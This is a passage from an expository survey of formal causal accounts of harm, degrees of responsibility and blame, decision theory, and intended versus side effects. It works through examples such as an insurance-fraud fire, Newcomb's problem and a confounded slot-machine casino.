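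The rival account has to distinguish these stories by their default levels. If the default is keeping both dollars in one story and surviving in the other, both actions are harmful. If we lower the captive's default to the death he already faced, the shooting is no longer harmful.

Richens and colleagues also argue that the rival account finds harm where there is none. In their example, an officer on a riverbank decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't try, so the soldier dies either way. On the rival account, the officer's decision is still an actual cause of the death, and therefore a harm, because a rescue attempt would have succeeded if the first sharpshooter had stayed inactive, as he actually did. The counterfactual formula gives zero harm. However, its path-specific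 version would also find harm if we ignored the officer's effect on the first sharpshooter. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by judging that nobody is asking about harm with that effect ignored.

### Choosing actions by the harm they do

Richens and colleagues make an agent avoid harm by subtracting a multiple of the expected harm from the expected utility. This is different from avoiding risk. In one of their examples, an assistant manages an investment with an uncertain return. It can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 to the return for certain. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, and if the penalty is large enough, it shrinks or cancels the investment. An assistant that penalises harm never reduces the expected return, because it doesn't count losses that the market would have caused anyway.

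They also apply the method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, taking a dose of zero as the default. A dose somewhat lower than the one with the largest average effect reduces expected harm by 90% and the effect on symptoms by only 2%. The calculation assumes that the chance terms in the equation for a patient's response would have had the same values at any dose.

Harm depends on counterfactuals, which even a perfect trial can leave open. For both treatments above, the recovery rates are compatible with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2. Richens and colleagues argue that one can still calculate tight upper bounds on harm without knowing the equations. These bounds allow a cautious choice in some cases, but here the bound is 0.2 for both treatments. To prefer treatment 1, a doctor must also know that it does nothing to the patients it fails to cure.

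A stronger reply from Richens and colleagues is that objectives that avoid counterfactuals go wrong too. They prove that, under mild conditions, this can happen to any objective that scores only the circumstances, the action and the outcome. The way actions lead to outcomes could change so that a policy scoring best on the objective does needless harm, meaning that another action would give the person at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Retraining the agent after the change does not help. The theorem shows that such changes exist, but not that they are common, so it gives a reason to care about the equations but no way to find them.

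### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Causation, as defined above, is all or nothing. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive. If he wins 11–0, no single vote is, yet it seems odd to say that none of his voters contributed to the result. Halpern describes a graded measure, degree of responsibility, that he and Hana Chockler proposed in 2004. An event's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that event. In the 6–5 vote, N is 0, so each of the six voters has responsibility 1. In the 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6.

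This calculation uses the older definition of causation, which lets us change other people's votes from what they actually were. Under the 2015 definition, a single vote in the 11–0 election is only part of a cause. Any six of the votes together form a full cause, which again suggests a share of one sixth.

Responsibility in this sense does not depend on what people knew. Halpern imagines a firing squad of ten marksmen. One has live bullets, the other nine have blanks, and none of them knows who has the live bullets. The one with live bullets has responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which averages an agent's responsibility over the situations the agent believed possible, or should have believed possible. Each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10.

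Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure something slightly different, which they call the degree of blameworthiness. They compare an action *a* with an alternative *b*:

blameworthiness = max(0, Pr(outcome | do(*a*)) − Pr(outcome | do(*b*))) × (N − extra cost of *b*) / N.

Here N is a number greater than the cost of any available action, and is unrelated to the N in the voting formula. The extra cost is how much more *b* would cost the agent than *a*, or 0 if *b* would cost no more. If there are several alternatives, we use the one that gives the highest result. The cost factor lowers the blame when the alternative would have cost the agent more. For example, if a man could have saved a stranger only by giving up his own life, his inaction raised the probability of the stranger's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him much.

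For the loss of Alice's car, the two probabilities are 1 and 0.1. If refraining costs Bob nothing extra, his blameworthiness is

(1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9.

The insurance money Bob would give up does not reduce his blameworthiness, since Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have in mind costs of the act itself, such as danger or effort. If a creditor had threatened to injure Bob unless he lit the fire, giving refraining an extra cost of 40, Bob's blameworthiness would fall to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 with N = 100, or to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 with N = 50. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is subjective, so the degree of blameworthiness is hard to interpret unless the cost is zero.

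The measures in this section give different results for Alice's car when the wiring is faulty. In the table below, the car has a value of 1, the default is not lighting the fire, and the wiring has an equation so that it can be part of a cause.

| Measure of Bob's part in the loss | Wiring sound | Wiring faulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| But-for test | cause | not a cause |
| Halpern and Pearl's definition (2015) | cause | part of a cause |
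| Counterfactual harm | 1 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 |
| Degree of blameworthiness | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Only blameworthiness is the same in both columns, because it depends on the probabilities before Bob acted. These need not be the probabilities Bob himself assigned. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings. We should judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read them. Likewise, Bob is no less blameworthy for never having wondered where Alice parks.

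### When cause, blame and intention come apart

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also analyse a well-known case by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith's drink, and Smith dies. Another man, Black, also wanted Smith dead. If Jones had not used the poison, Black would have given him a loaded gun and persuaded him to shoot Smith. Jones acted freely, but he would have killed Smith even if he had decided against the poison.

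Black has the same role here as Billy in the bottle example. Black did not intervene. If we hold that fixed and remove the poison, Smith lives, so the poisoning is an actual cause of his death. Jones presumably also intended the death. But if Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died either way, so Jones's blameworthiness is 0. If Black had only a 70% chance of succeeding, Jones's blameworthiness would be 0.3, assuming that the poison was sure to work and that Jones had nothing to lose by refraining.

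It is hard to accept that Jones deserves no blame for deliberately poisoning Smith just because Black would otherwise have made sure Smith died. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend the result partly by saying that it is unrealistic to be certain Smith would have died anyway. They could also appeal to their rule about whose probabilities to use. In many versions of the story, Jones doesn't know that Black exists. Given what Jones could reasonably have believed, Smith would probably have lived if Jones had left his drink alone, so Jones's blameworthiness is close to 1. It is 0 only if we use the probabilities of someone who knows about Black.

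Jones causes and intends a death, yet this formula assigns him no blame for it. Bob may be to blame for the loss of the car even though he did not intend it, because his blameworthiness depends only on how much he raised the probability of the loss and what it would have cost him to refrain. Ward and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, agents actually cause the outcomes they intend, but agents also cause many things they don't intend.

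## Putting a decision-maker into a causal model

The garage model leaves out Bob's reasons for lighting the fire. D only copies an unnamed factor, and intervening on D treats the match as though someone outside the model had lit it. But Bob acted because of his beliefs, his wishes and whatever he noticed that evening. If those causes also affect the outcome, overriding them may discard information he could have used, while keeping them may lead him to treat his own choice as a symptom of something he can't change.

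### Acts and actions

In *Causality*, Pearl distinguishes two ways of looking at a choice. To an observer, Bob's lighting the fire is an *act*, an event with causes, and the observer can treat it as evidence about those causes. To Bob while he is deciding, it is an *action*, an option whose consequences he compares with those of other options. An investigator who learns that Bob lit the fire may infer that he was short of money, but Bob would be mistaken to refrain from lighting it in order to be less short of money.

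The mistake is to treat a value one has produced as if one had merely observed it. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, gives the example of a barometer, which tells us nothing about the coming weather if we set the reading ourselves. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, notes that patients who made this mistake would avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely. He therefore calculates the expected utility of an option x from interventional probabilities:

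EU(x) = sum over outcomes y of Pr(y | do(X = x)) × U(y),

where U(y) is the utility of outcome y.

Pearl also represents an intervention inside the model by adding a variable F as a further cause of X. When F is "idle", X follows its usual equation, and when F is do(x), X takes the value x. Conditioning on F = do(x) in the enlarged model gives the same probabilities as replacing the equation for X in the original model. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, likewise argues that probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities of a certain kind. The construction works because F has no causes in the model and affects the outcome only through X. Philosophers disagree about whether an ordinary choice has a cause with these properties.

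### Is a choice an intervention?

Much of the disagreement concerns Newcomb's problem. A predictor has studied an agent and put $1 million in a closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise. An open box holds $1,000, and she may take both. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both gets her $1,000 more. But people who take only the closed box usually find the million in it. Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probabilities, so it recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes, so it recommends taking both.

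In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argue that much of this debate is misplaced. The agent can condition on the event that she takes one box, or on an intervention that brings this event about. Conditioning on the event makes the million likely, but conditioning on the intervention doesn't change its probability, because the intervention cuts the link between her choice and the disposition that the predictor detected. The two camps could then use the same formula for expected utility and disagree only about what to condition on. In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016), Hitchcock extends the proposal to decisions involving crystal balls and time travellers.

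Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* (2017) objects that real choices may not qualify as interventions. Suppose the agent's disposition completely determines what she takes, and the predictor sometimes errs only because its evidence about her disposition is imperfect. Nothing independent of the disposition affects her choice, so no intervention on the choice is available. She still faces a decision, as a robot running a fixed program would. By contrast, if random electrical fluctuations in her muscles sometimes make her reach for one box, they meet the technical definition of an intervention, although she has no control over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* also distinguishes interventions from free actions, and treats the technical notion of intervention as a better basis for a theory of causation.

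Schwarz develops a further objection, from Reuben Stern, about an agent who doesn't know which causal model is true. Suppose she gives two models equal credence. In one of them, an intervention that makes her smoke and a certain health outcome each have probability 0.9. In the other, each has probability 0.1. The intervention and the outcome are independent within each model, so she is certain that intervening doesn't affect the outcome. But the intervention is evidence for the first model, and conditioning on it raises her credence in that model from 0.5 to 0.9. Her probability for the outcome rises from 0.5 to

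0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

She would therefore be acting on a spurious correlation even though she conditioned on an intervention. Stern proposes calculating expected utility separately within each model, then averaging the results using the credences she had before considering the option. The probability of the outcome then stays at 0.5. Schwarz argues that this remedy makes interventions unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, the closed box can be full in one model and empty in the other. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in each model, even with ordinary conditioning.

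Causal inference research has settled how to calculate the effects of an intervention in a given model. Pearl claims that it has also settled which probabilities a decision-maker should use, but knowing how to calculate these effects does not establish whether her choice is an intervention or which model she should use. The disagreement doesn't affect Bob's original problem, because conditioning and intervening give the same numbers there.

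MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) classify competing decision theories using *mechanised* causal models, in which the rule that determines a variable is itself a variable. This lets one ask what would happen if the agent's decision rule changed, as well as what would happen if a single choice changed. Changes to the rule matter for functional decision theory, which evaluates the decision procedure that an agent may share with a predictor's simulation of the agent.

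### Can an agent predict its own choice?

An agent needs a probability for her own choice in order to condition on it. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that she should not assign one while she is still deliberating. One argument for this view is that if we offer Bob a bet that he will light the fire, he can make sure of winning, so the odds he accepts reflect what he is prepared to do rather than how strongly he believes he will do it. Critics reply that he may still have such a belief, even if bets measure it poorly. For example, a man wondering whether to have a third drink can be fairly sure that he will.

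*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes another problem, which arises for a deterministic agent with an accurate description of itself and its surroundings. The agent gives probability 0 to any action it will not take, so probabilities conditional on that action are undefined. Adding a little randomness makes them defined but can make them misleading. Suppose the agent would take the best action only if cosmic rays had damaged its hardware. Conditional on taking that action, it would expect to be faulty and to pay a large sum for a reset, so the best action could look worse than an inferior one. An intervention avoids this difficulty. We can replace Bob's equation with D = 0 even if he was certain to light the fire, because the other equations still determine what happens.

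Some evidential decision theorists accept that agents predict themselves but deny that this causes mistakes. If Bob lights fires only when his friend has promised to approve the claim, an observer can infer the promise from the fire, but Bob already knew about the promise, so he learns nothing new from his own act. The beliefs and desires behind a choice may carry all the information that the choice would provide about its causes. An agent who knows them can safely use ordinary conditional probabilities.

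*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) applies this idea to Tereza, who must decide whether to flee. Death has predicted where she will be and is waiting there, so the more she leans towards one place, the more reason she has to prefer the other. In the philosopher Simon Huttegger's model of deliberation, her probabilities for her own acts shift as she thinks. Her probability of fleeing settles at 0.474, where all her options have equal expected utility. The model uses probabilities for one's own acts, which Spohn and Levi wanted to exclude. It also assumes that Tereza knows her own beliefs and desires, a strong assumption for most people.

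*Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) describes how an agent can treat its behaviour as free without denying that it has causes. When a person sees an event as coming from herself, she marks it as an intervention, even though the event still results from decision processes in the world, which she does not directly control. A model can represent this by marking one variable as the agent's decision and leaving its equation unspecified.

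### Influence models

Ward and colleagues use structural causal influence models, or influence models for short, which divide the variables inside the model into three kinds. Chance variables describe the situation, decision variables describe what the agent does, and utility variables put numbers on what the agent cares about. Every variable except the decision has an equation. Each also has its own background variable, and the background variables are independent of one another. Ward and colleagues allow only one decision, though in that decision the agent can choose a whole rule for acting over time.

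An arrow into the decision is an information link, which means that the agent observes the variable at the start of the arrow before choosing. The link doesn't specify how the agent responds to what it observes. The agent's policy does this with a rule that gives an action for each possible set of observations. Policies in this framework are deterministic, but an agent can randomise if one of its observations is a private random number.

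A policy supplies the missing equation for the decision, which turns the influence model into an ordinary structural causal model. All the earlier methods for computing interventions and counterfactuals then apply. To find the policy's expected utility, we add up the utility variables in each setting and average the totals over the settings. The agent's task is to choose a policy with the highest expected utility.

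For Bob, let W and P be chance variables that copy background factors, and let D be his decision. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to him, the loss of Alice's car costs him 2, and lighting the fire costs him 1 in trouble. His total utility is then 10I − 2C − D. We calculated earlier that lighting the fire leads to payment with probability 0.8 and certainly destroys the car. If he refrains, these probabilities are 0.08 and 0.1. Therefore

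EU(light) = 10 × 0.8 − 2 × 1 − 1 = 5

EU(refrain) = 10 × 0.08 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6.

Bob prefers to light the fire even though he would rather spare the car.

D has no information links so far, so Bob has only two policies. Suppose a clerk tells him in advance whether the insurer would contest a claim. This adds an information link from P to D and gives him two more policies. If the insurer will not contest the claim, lighting the fire is worth 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 and not lighting it is worth 0.1 × (10 − 2) = 0.8. If the insurer will contest it, lighting the fire is worth −3 and not lighting it is worth −0.2. Weighting these values by 0.8 and 0.2 gives the following totals.

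| Policy | Expected utility |
| --- | --- |
| Always light the fire | 5 |
| Never light it | 0.6 |
| Light it only if the insurer won't contest | 5.56 |
| Light it only if the insurer will contest | 0.04 |

The clerk's information is worth 0.56 to Bob. With it, his best policy is to set D equal to P, so his fires would be evidence about the insurer, as they were when he relied on his friend's promise.

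An agent's utilities don't always determine which policy it will choose. In another example from Ward and colleagues, an algorithm recommends videos and receives a utility of 1 whenever the user watches. Its input includes whether the user prefers comedy or drama. The user watches anything that matches this preference and anything addictive. The algorithm can get the maximum utility either by always matching the preference or by always showing addictive content.

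Influence models are related to the influence diagrams that decision analysts developed earlier. Pearl complains that with these diagrams, the analyst must anticipate every relevant action and give it a variable. For an electrical circuit, it would be awkward to include a variable for every component that someone might replace. An ordinary causal model lets us intervene on any part of the circuit without planning for it in advance. Influence models also let us intervene on any variable, but the modeller still has to list the agent's options. For example, Bob's model doesn't include selling the garage as an option, so it can't show whether he would have preferred that. Compagno and Zennaro make the more basic objection that including the agent in this way reduces it to one more mechanism.

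### The agent's model and the true one

Bob's expected utilities depend on whose probabilities we use. Suppose the insurer has recently begun investigating almost every fire, so the true probability that a claim goes uncontested is 0.2, but Bob still believes it is 0.8. Under the true probabilities, lighting the fire has an expected utility of 10 × 0.2 − 3 = −1, while refraining has an expected utility of 10 × 0.02 − 0.2 = 0. Bob's decision to light the fire is therefore poor under the true model, even though it is good under his own.

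Ward and colleagues note that an influence model can represent either the agent's beliefs (a subjective model) or reality (an objective model). We need the subjective model to find out why Bob lit the fire or what he expected to happen, and the objective model to find out what the fire changed or what would have happened without it. Confusing the two could make Bob's motives look much stranger than they were. For example, an observer who knew that insurers contest most claims, and assumed that Bob knew it too, might conclude that he wanted to get rid of the garage or to hurt Alice.

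An agent's model can also contain different variables from an accurate one. Ward and colleagues describe Louis, who plans to kill his uncle. On the way to his uncle's house, he becomes so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. An accurate model has one variable for whether this person dies. Louis's model has separate variables for the uncle and the pedestrian, since he believes they are two people. Correcting his probabilities alone would not make his model accurate.

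Ward and colleagues recommend that an observer inferring an agent's intentions from its behaviour use the objective model, because that is usually the model the observer has. This works only if the agent's behaviour is well adapted to the real situation, which it isn't when Bob is wrong about the insurer or when Louis fails to recognise his uncle.

### When an impulse carries information

An agent can also overlook evidence in its own inclinations, even when its model of its options is correct. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes an imaginary casino with two slot machines. Gamblers are equally likely to be drunk or sober, and the machines are equally likely to be blinking or not. Sober gamblers are drawn to machine 1 when the machines aren't blinking and to machine 2 when they are. Drunk gamblers are drawn to the opposite machine in each case.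 The gamblers don't know that these factors influence them, but the casino does, and it sets the machines to detect drunkenness and pay out as follows.

| Gambler | Blinking | First impulse | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sober | no | machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | yes | machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | no | machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
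| Drunk | yes | machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In each row, the machine that attracts the gambler is the worse one. The four rows are equally likely, so people who follow their impulse win with probability 0.15 on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. State inspectors check this by paying gamblers to play a machine chosen at random, and they find a rate of exactly 0.30 on each:

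machine 1: (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30

machine 2: (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.30.

The casino passes the inspection while paying its ordinary customers half the legal minimum. The randomised result correctly gives the effect of sending everyone to the same machine, but it misleads a gambler because it averages over people with different impulses, and she knows her own. Among gamblers drawn to machine 1, the chance of winning on machine 2 is (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45. Gamblers drawn to machine 2 have the same chance of winning on machine 1. Always going against the impulse therefore wins three times as often as following it, and 1.5 times as often as choosing at random.

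A gambler could work this out without ever seeing the casino's table. Half of all gamblers are drawn to machine 2, and records show that they win on it with probability 0.15. The average for everyone sent to machine 2 is 0.30. If q is the chance of winning there for those drawn to machine 1, then

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q,

so q = 0.45. This q is a counterfactual probability, since it describes how people who were about to play machine 1 would do on machine 2. As in the earlier drug example, the answer comes from combining randomised data with records of free choices.

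Bareinboim and colleagues turn this into a general rule. An agent about to take action x should compare its options using the outcome probabilities for agents about to take x, then choose the best option, even if it isn't x. The calculation above gives these probabilities when there are only two options. With more, an experimenter can interrupt agents just before they act, record what they were about to do, and randomise the action separately within each group of agents who were about to do the same thing.

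They ran simulations comparing Thompson sampling, a standard method for learning which machine pays best, with two versions that take account of the impulse. They also tested a second casino in which machine 1 looks better in the records of free choices (0.40 against 0.15) but machine 2 looks better in a randomised trial (0.375 against 0.35). Going against the impulse is again the best policy. The table shows average regret over 1,000 plays, roughly the number of wins lost compared with a player who always picks the better machine.

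| Method | First casino | Second casino |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Thompson sampling | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| With the impulse recorded | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| With the impulse and past records of free choices | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from recording the impulse. In the first casino, the standard method does no better than tossing a coin, however long it runs, because the two machines have the same average.

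In an influence model, the impulse is a chance variable with an information link to the decision. The impulse is an act in Pearl's sense, so the gambler may treat it as evidence about herself, while her final choice is still an action. This requires that drink and blinking lights affect her final choice only through the impulse. If drunk gamblers were more likely to overrule their impulses, the people who switched would not be typical of those who felt the impulse, and records of how often they won would mislead the next gambler.

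Bareinboim and colleagues also call the impulse an "intention", meaning what the gambler is about to do. This differs from the intention with which someone acts, which concerns what she hopes to achieve. Every gambler in the casino intends to win in this second sense, whichever machine she is first drawn to.

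## Telling intended outcomes from side effects

An influence model records Bob's options, what he expects from each and what he values, but it does not list his reasons for lighting the fire. To extract those reasons, Compagno (2024) proposes in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* controlling for some of the action's effects, whereas researchers who want to know what an action causes control for whatever caused the action.

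### Where the simplest test fails

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner begin with the simple test already applied to Bob, under which an agent intends an outcome if he would not have acted had his action made no difference to it. They apply it to Louis, who plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance, so his death has a utility of 100 for Louis. Going to jail has a utility of −200. Suppose, to complete the example, that the risk of jail is 10%. Planting the bomb then has an expected utility of 100 − 20 = 80.

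Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus were about to die of a heart attack, but he would still plant it if Sibella were the one about to die. The test correctly implies that he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

Now suppose that Louis wants both of them dead and each death is worth 50 to him. Planting the bomb still gains him 80 overall. But if Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still gain 50 from Sibella's death and lose 20 by planting the bomb, so he would go ahead. The same holds with the names reversed. By the simple test he intends neither death, although the two deaths are his only reasons for planting the bomb.

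The simple test fails because either death alone would be enough reason for Louis to plant the bomb. If the risk of jail were 40%, his expected loss from planting it would be 80, and he would do it only to kill both victims. He would then call it off if he learned that either victim was going to die anyway, so the test would count both deaths as intended.

Ward and colleagues give another example. Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough to make her give. Whether the simple test works for her depends on how much she values each benefit and what the donation costs, which they don't specify. Suppose each benefit is worth 4. If the donation costs 10, she needs all three, so guaranteeing any one of them would stop her giving. If it costs 7, any two are enough, so she would still give if one were guaranteed,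 and by the test she intends none of them.

### Removing parts of the diagram

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) avoids this problem by testing sets of outcomes. It starts from an influence diagram and the policy with the highest expected utility. It then takes the outcome the agent can foresee from that policy with the highest product of utility and probability. To sort the nodes in this outcome into intended ones and side effects, we delete a set of nodes from the diagram and work out the best policy again. If the best policy changes, and deleting a smaller set would not have changed it, the agent intends the values of the deleted nodes.

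Deleting the payment makes lighting the fire worth −3 to Bob and refraining −0.2, so he would refrain, which means the payment is intended. Deleting the car makes lighting the fire worth 7 and refraining 0.8, so he would still light it, which means the loss of the car is a side effect. For Louis, deleting either death alone does not change his choice, but deleting both does, so he intends the pair.

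Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also apply a small penalty to any action other than the agent's default. Without this penalty, an agent with nothing left to gain might be indifferent between acting and doing nothing, and the calculation would not show a change of policy.

It is less clear what deleting the garage would mean, since the equations for the payment and the car both refer to it. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, calls node removal ambiguous and instead forbids a node from taking the value it has in the foreseen outcome. If the garage cannot burn, lighting the fire brings Bob only trouble, so he would not light it, and the burning is therefore intended. But Ashton's version tests nodes one at a time, which brings back the problem with Louis. Ashton discusses a plane owner who plants a bomb and has two insurance policies, either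 of which would make the bomb worthwhile. Under his test, the owner intends neither payout, and he suggests testing larger sets of nodes as one remedy.

### Fixing outcomes as the action would have left them

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner keep every variable in the model. They ask how good an alternative would be if some of the outcomes came out just as the chosen action would have made them. An agent intends to affect a set of variables O by doing *a* if there is a set O′, containing everything in O and possibly more, such that:

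1. EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with O′ as it would be under *a*) for at least one alternative *b* in the reference set.
2. No smaller part of O′ satisfies condition 1.

The reference set contains the actions with which we compare *a*. For Bob it contains only refraining.

Condition 1 expresses the idea behind the simple test, that if the agent could have O′ anyway, some alternative would be at least as good as what he did. The superset clause, which lets O′ be larger than O, handles cases such as Louis's. When he values each death at 50, the bomb is worth 80. Doing nothing is worth 50 if only Rufus dies anyway, 50 if only Sibella does, and 100 if both do. Only the pair of deaths satisfies condition 1, and since Rufus's death belongs to that pair, Louis intends to affect whether Rufus dies.

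Without condition 2, the minimality condition, the superset clause would count too many outcomes as intended. When Louis cares only about Rufus, doing nothing is worth 100 to him if both victims die anyway. This is more than 80, so the pair again satisfies condition 1. But Rufus's death alone would make doing nothing worth 100, so the pair is not minimal, and Sibella's death remains a side effect.

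Lighting the fire is worth 5 to Bob. The table gives the value of not lighting it when various outcomes are held as they would have been if he had lit it.

| Fixed as under lighting | Value of refraining | At least 5? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 10 × 0.08 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6 | no |
| payment | 10 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 7.8 | yes |
| garage | 10 × 0.8 − 2 × 1 = 6 | yes |
| car | 10 × 0.08 − 2 × 1 = −1.2 | no |
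| car and payment | 10 × 0.8 − 2 × 1 = 6 | yes |

If the payment is fixed, Bob gets the money in exactly those settings where the fire would have brought it, which have a total probability of 0.8. The garage and the car burn only if the wiring is faulty. Bob would rather have this than light the fire, so he intends the payment.

If we fix the garage variable at "burned", the garage burns even if Bob doesn't light the fire. The payment and the car still follow from their usual equations, and Bob's utility is higher by 1 because he avoids the trouble of lighting the fire. He therefore intends the burning too. The test alone doesn't separate means from ends, but the utility function has a term for the payment and none for the garage, so Bob wants the garage burned only for what follows from it.

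The loss of the car does not satisfy condition 1, because guaranteeing it gives Bob no reason to put the matches away. Guaranteeing the payment as well raises the value of refraining to 6, but guaranteeing the payment alone raises it to 7.8, so {car, payment} is not minimal. Any other set that contains the car and satisfies condition 1 also contains the payment or the garage, and is not minimal for the same reason. The destruction of the car is therefore a side effect.

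The test for minimality has to cover every smaller set, including those that leave out the outcome being tested. When Ashton restates the definition, he checks only smaller sets that contain that outcome. The only such subset of {car, payment} is the car alone, at −1.2, so the pair would pass as minimal and Bob would count as intending to destroy Alice's car. By the same reasoning, Ashton's plane owner would count as intending the passengers' deaths, though Ashton concludes the opposite.

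Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition also implies that Bob intends the payment and intends the burning, but does not intend the two together, because {garage, payment} isn't minimal either. This is a drawback because logicians often require that someone who intends each of two things also intends them together, and the logic in *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) satisfies this requirement. Anyone using the definition can avoid most of this problem by asking about one variable at a time.

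Bob's case also shows why a definition of intention needs to consider what the agent values. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) counts it as evidence that an agent intends to reach a set of states if its policy makes reaching them as probable as possible. Lighting the fire maximizes the probability of both the payment and the loss of Alice's car, so the criterion cannot distinguish between them.

### Side effects that the law counts anyway

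Ashton uses this account of direct intent to define indirect intent, which he calls oblique intent. An agent who intends one outcome also obliquely intends another if its probability under the chosen action is above some threshold, such as 0.95. The loss of Alice's car is obliquely intended under this definition.

A second clause uses the probability of the side effect given that the intended outcome occurs. Suppose the plane owner's bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off. The passengers will probably live, but they are certain to die if he collects the insurance, so he obliquely intends their deaths. The clause follows a draft English statute, under which a person intends a result if he knows it would occur in the ordinary course of events were he to succeed in his purpose.

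Neither clause refers to the agent's utilities, which should make them easier to apply in court. But they also don't compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. If Bob's model had a variable for whether the sun rises the next morning, then by these clauses he would obliquely intend the sunrise. Requiring the action to raise the probability of the outcome would exclude such cases.

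### How hard the test is to compute

Bob's model has three outcome variables, so there are eight sets to check, counting the empty one. With 30 variables there would be more than a billion. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that deciding whether an event is part of an actual cause is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and they conjecture that the same is true of deciding whether an agent intended an outcome. Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP in the hierarchy that computer scientists use to rank hard problems. The difficulty comes from having to find a set that satisfies condition 1 and also show that no smaller set does.

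They expect the problem to be easier in practice, because few outcomes usually matter to an agent's utility. If no relevant set has more than *k* members, the computing time is a polynomial of degree *k*. With 30 variables and sets of up to three, there are about 4,500 sets to check. Each check still averages over all the settings, whose number doubles with each additional two-valued background variable.

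### Compared with which alternatives?

With more than two actions, the modeler must choose which ones go into the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reject using every action except the one the agent took, because of an example about Daniel, a philanthropist who values each school and each clinic at 1. Program 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and program 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each has an overhead of 1, so the programs are worth 8 and 6 respectively. Daniel can also do nothing, which is worth 0.

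Daniel chooses program 1. If he were guaranteed its 5 schools anyway, program 2 would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, and he would switch. If he were guaranteed its 4 clinics, program 2 would be worth only 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, and he would not. With both alternatives in the reference set, the definition implies that Daniel intends to support schools but not clinics, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think is wrong. If we compare program 1 only with doing nothing, guaranteeing the schools or the clinics alone would not make him switch, since they are worth 5 and 4 and program 1 is worth 8. Guaranteeing both would, since together they are worth 9. The definition then implies that he intends to support both.

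Doing nothing is not always the right comparison either. In a second example, an agent can save George, or save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes. Each life is worth 10 to him, the shoes are worth 10.5, and the bother of any rescue subtracts 1. Saving George is therefore worth 9 and saving the other two is worth 8.5, so he saves George. His shoes are irrelevant if we compare this choice with doing nothing, because they stay clean either way. They matter when the alternative is saving Tom and Jim, which would be worth 19 if the shoes were going to stay clean regardless.

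The third example is a choice between two jobs that each pay $1,000. The first would impress the agent's girlfriend, and the second would please his parents. He values the money at 5, impressing his girlfriend at 3 and pleasing his parents at 2, and subtracts 1 for the effort of working.

| What the agent does | Compared with | What he intends to affect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel funds program 1 | program 2 and doing nothing | schools |
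| Daniel funds program 1 | doing nothing | schools and clinics |
| He saves George | doing nothing | George's survival |
| He saves George | saving Tom and Jim | George's survival, the shoes |
| He takes the first job | taking no job | the money and his girlfriend's opinion |
| He takes the first job | taking the second job | his girlfriend's opinion |

A modeller can apparently change which outcomes count as intended by choosing a different reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner raise this objection themselves. They reply that a smaller set takes less computing time, that people often compare an action with doing nothing or with what others expect of them, and that each reasonable viewpoint, such as society's, may suggest an action to include. They accept that people may still disagree about the right model, as people do about causation.

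Computing time is a reason to keep the set small, but it doesn't help decide what to put in it. The appeal to natural defaults is better, though in these examples Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner seem to know the answer they want before they choose the set. A more convincing defence is that the different verdicts answer different questions. The man works for the money and chooses this job to impress his girlfriend. Both statements are true, but each needs its comparison stated to be complete.

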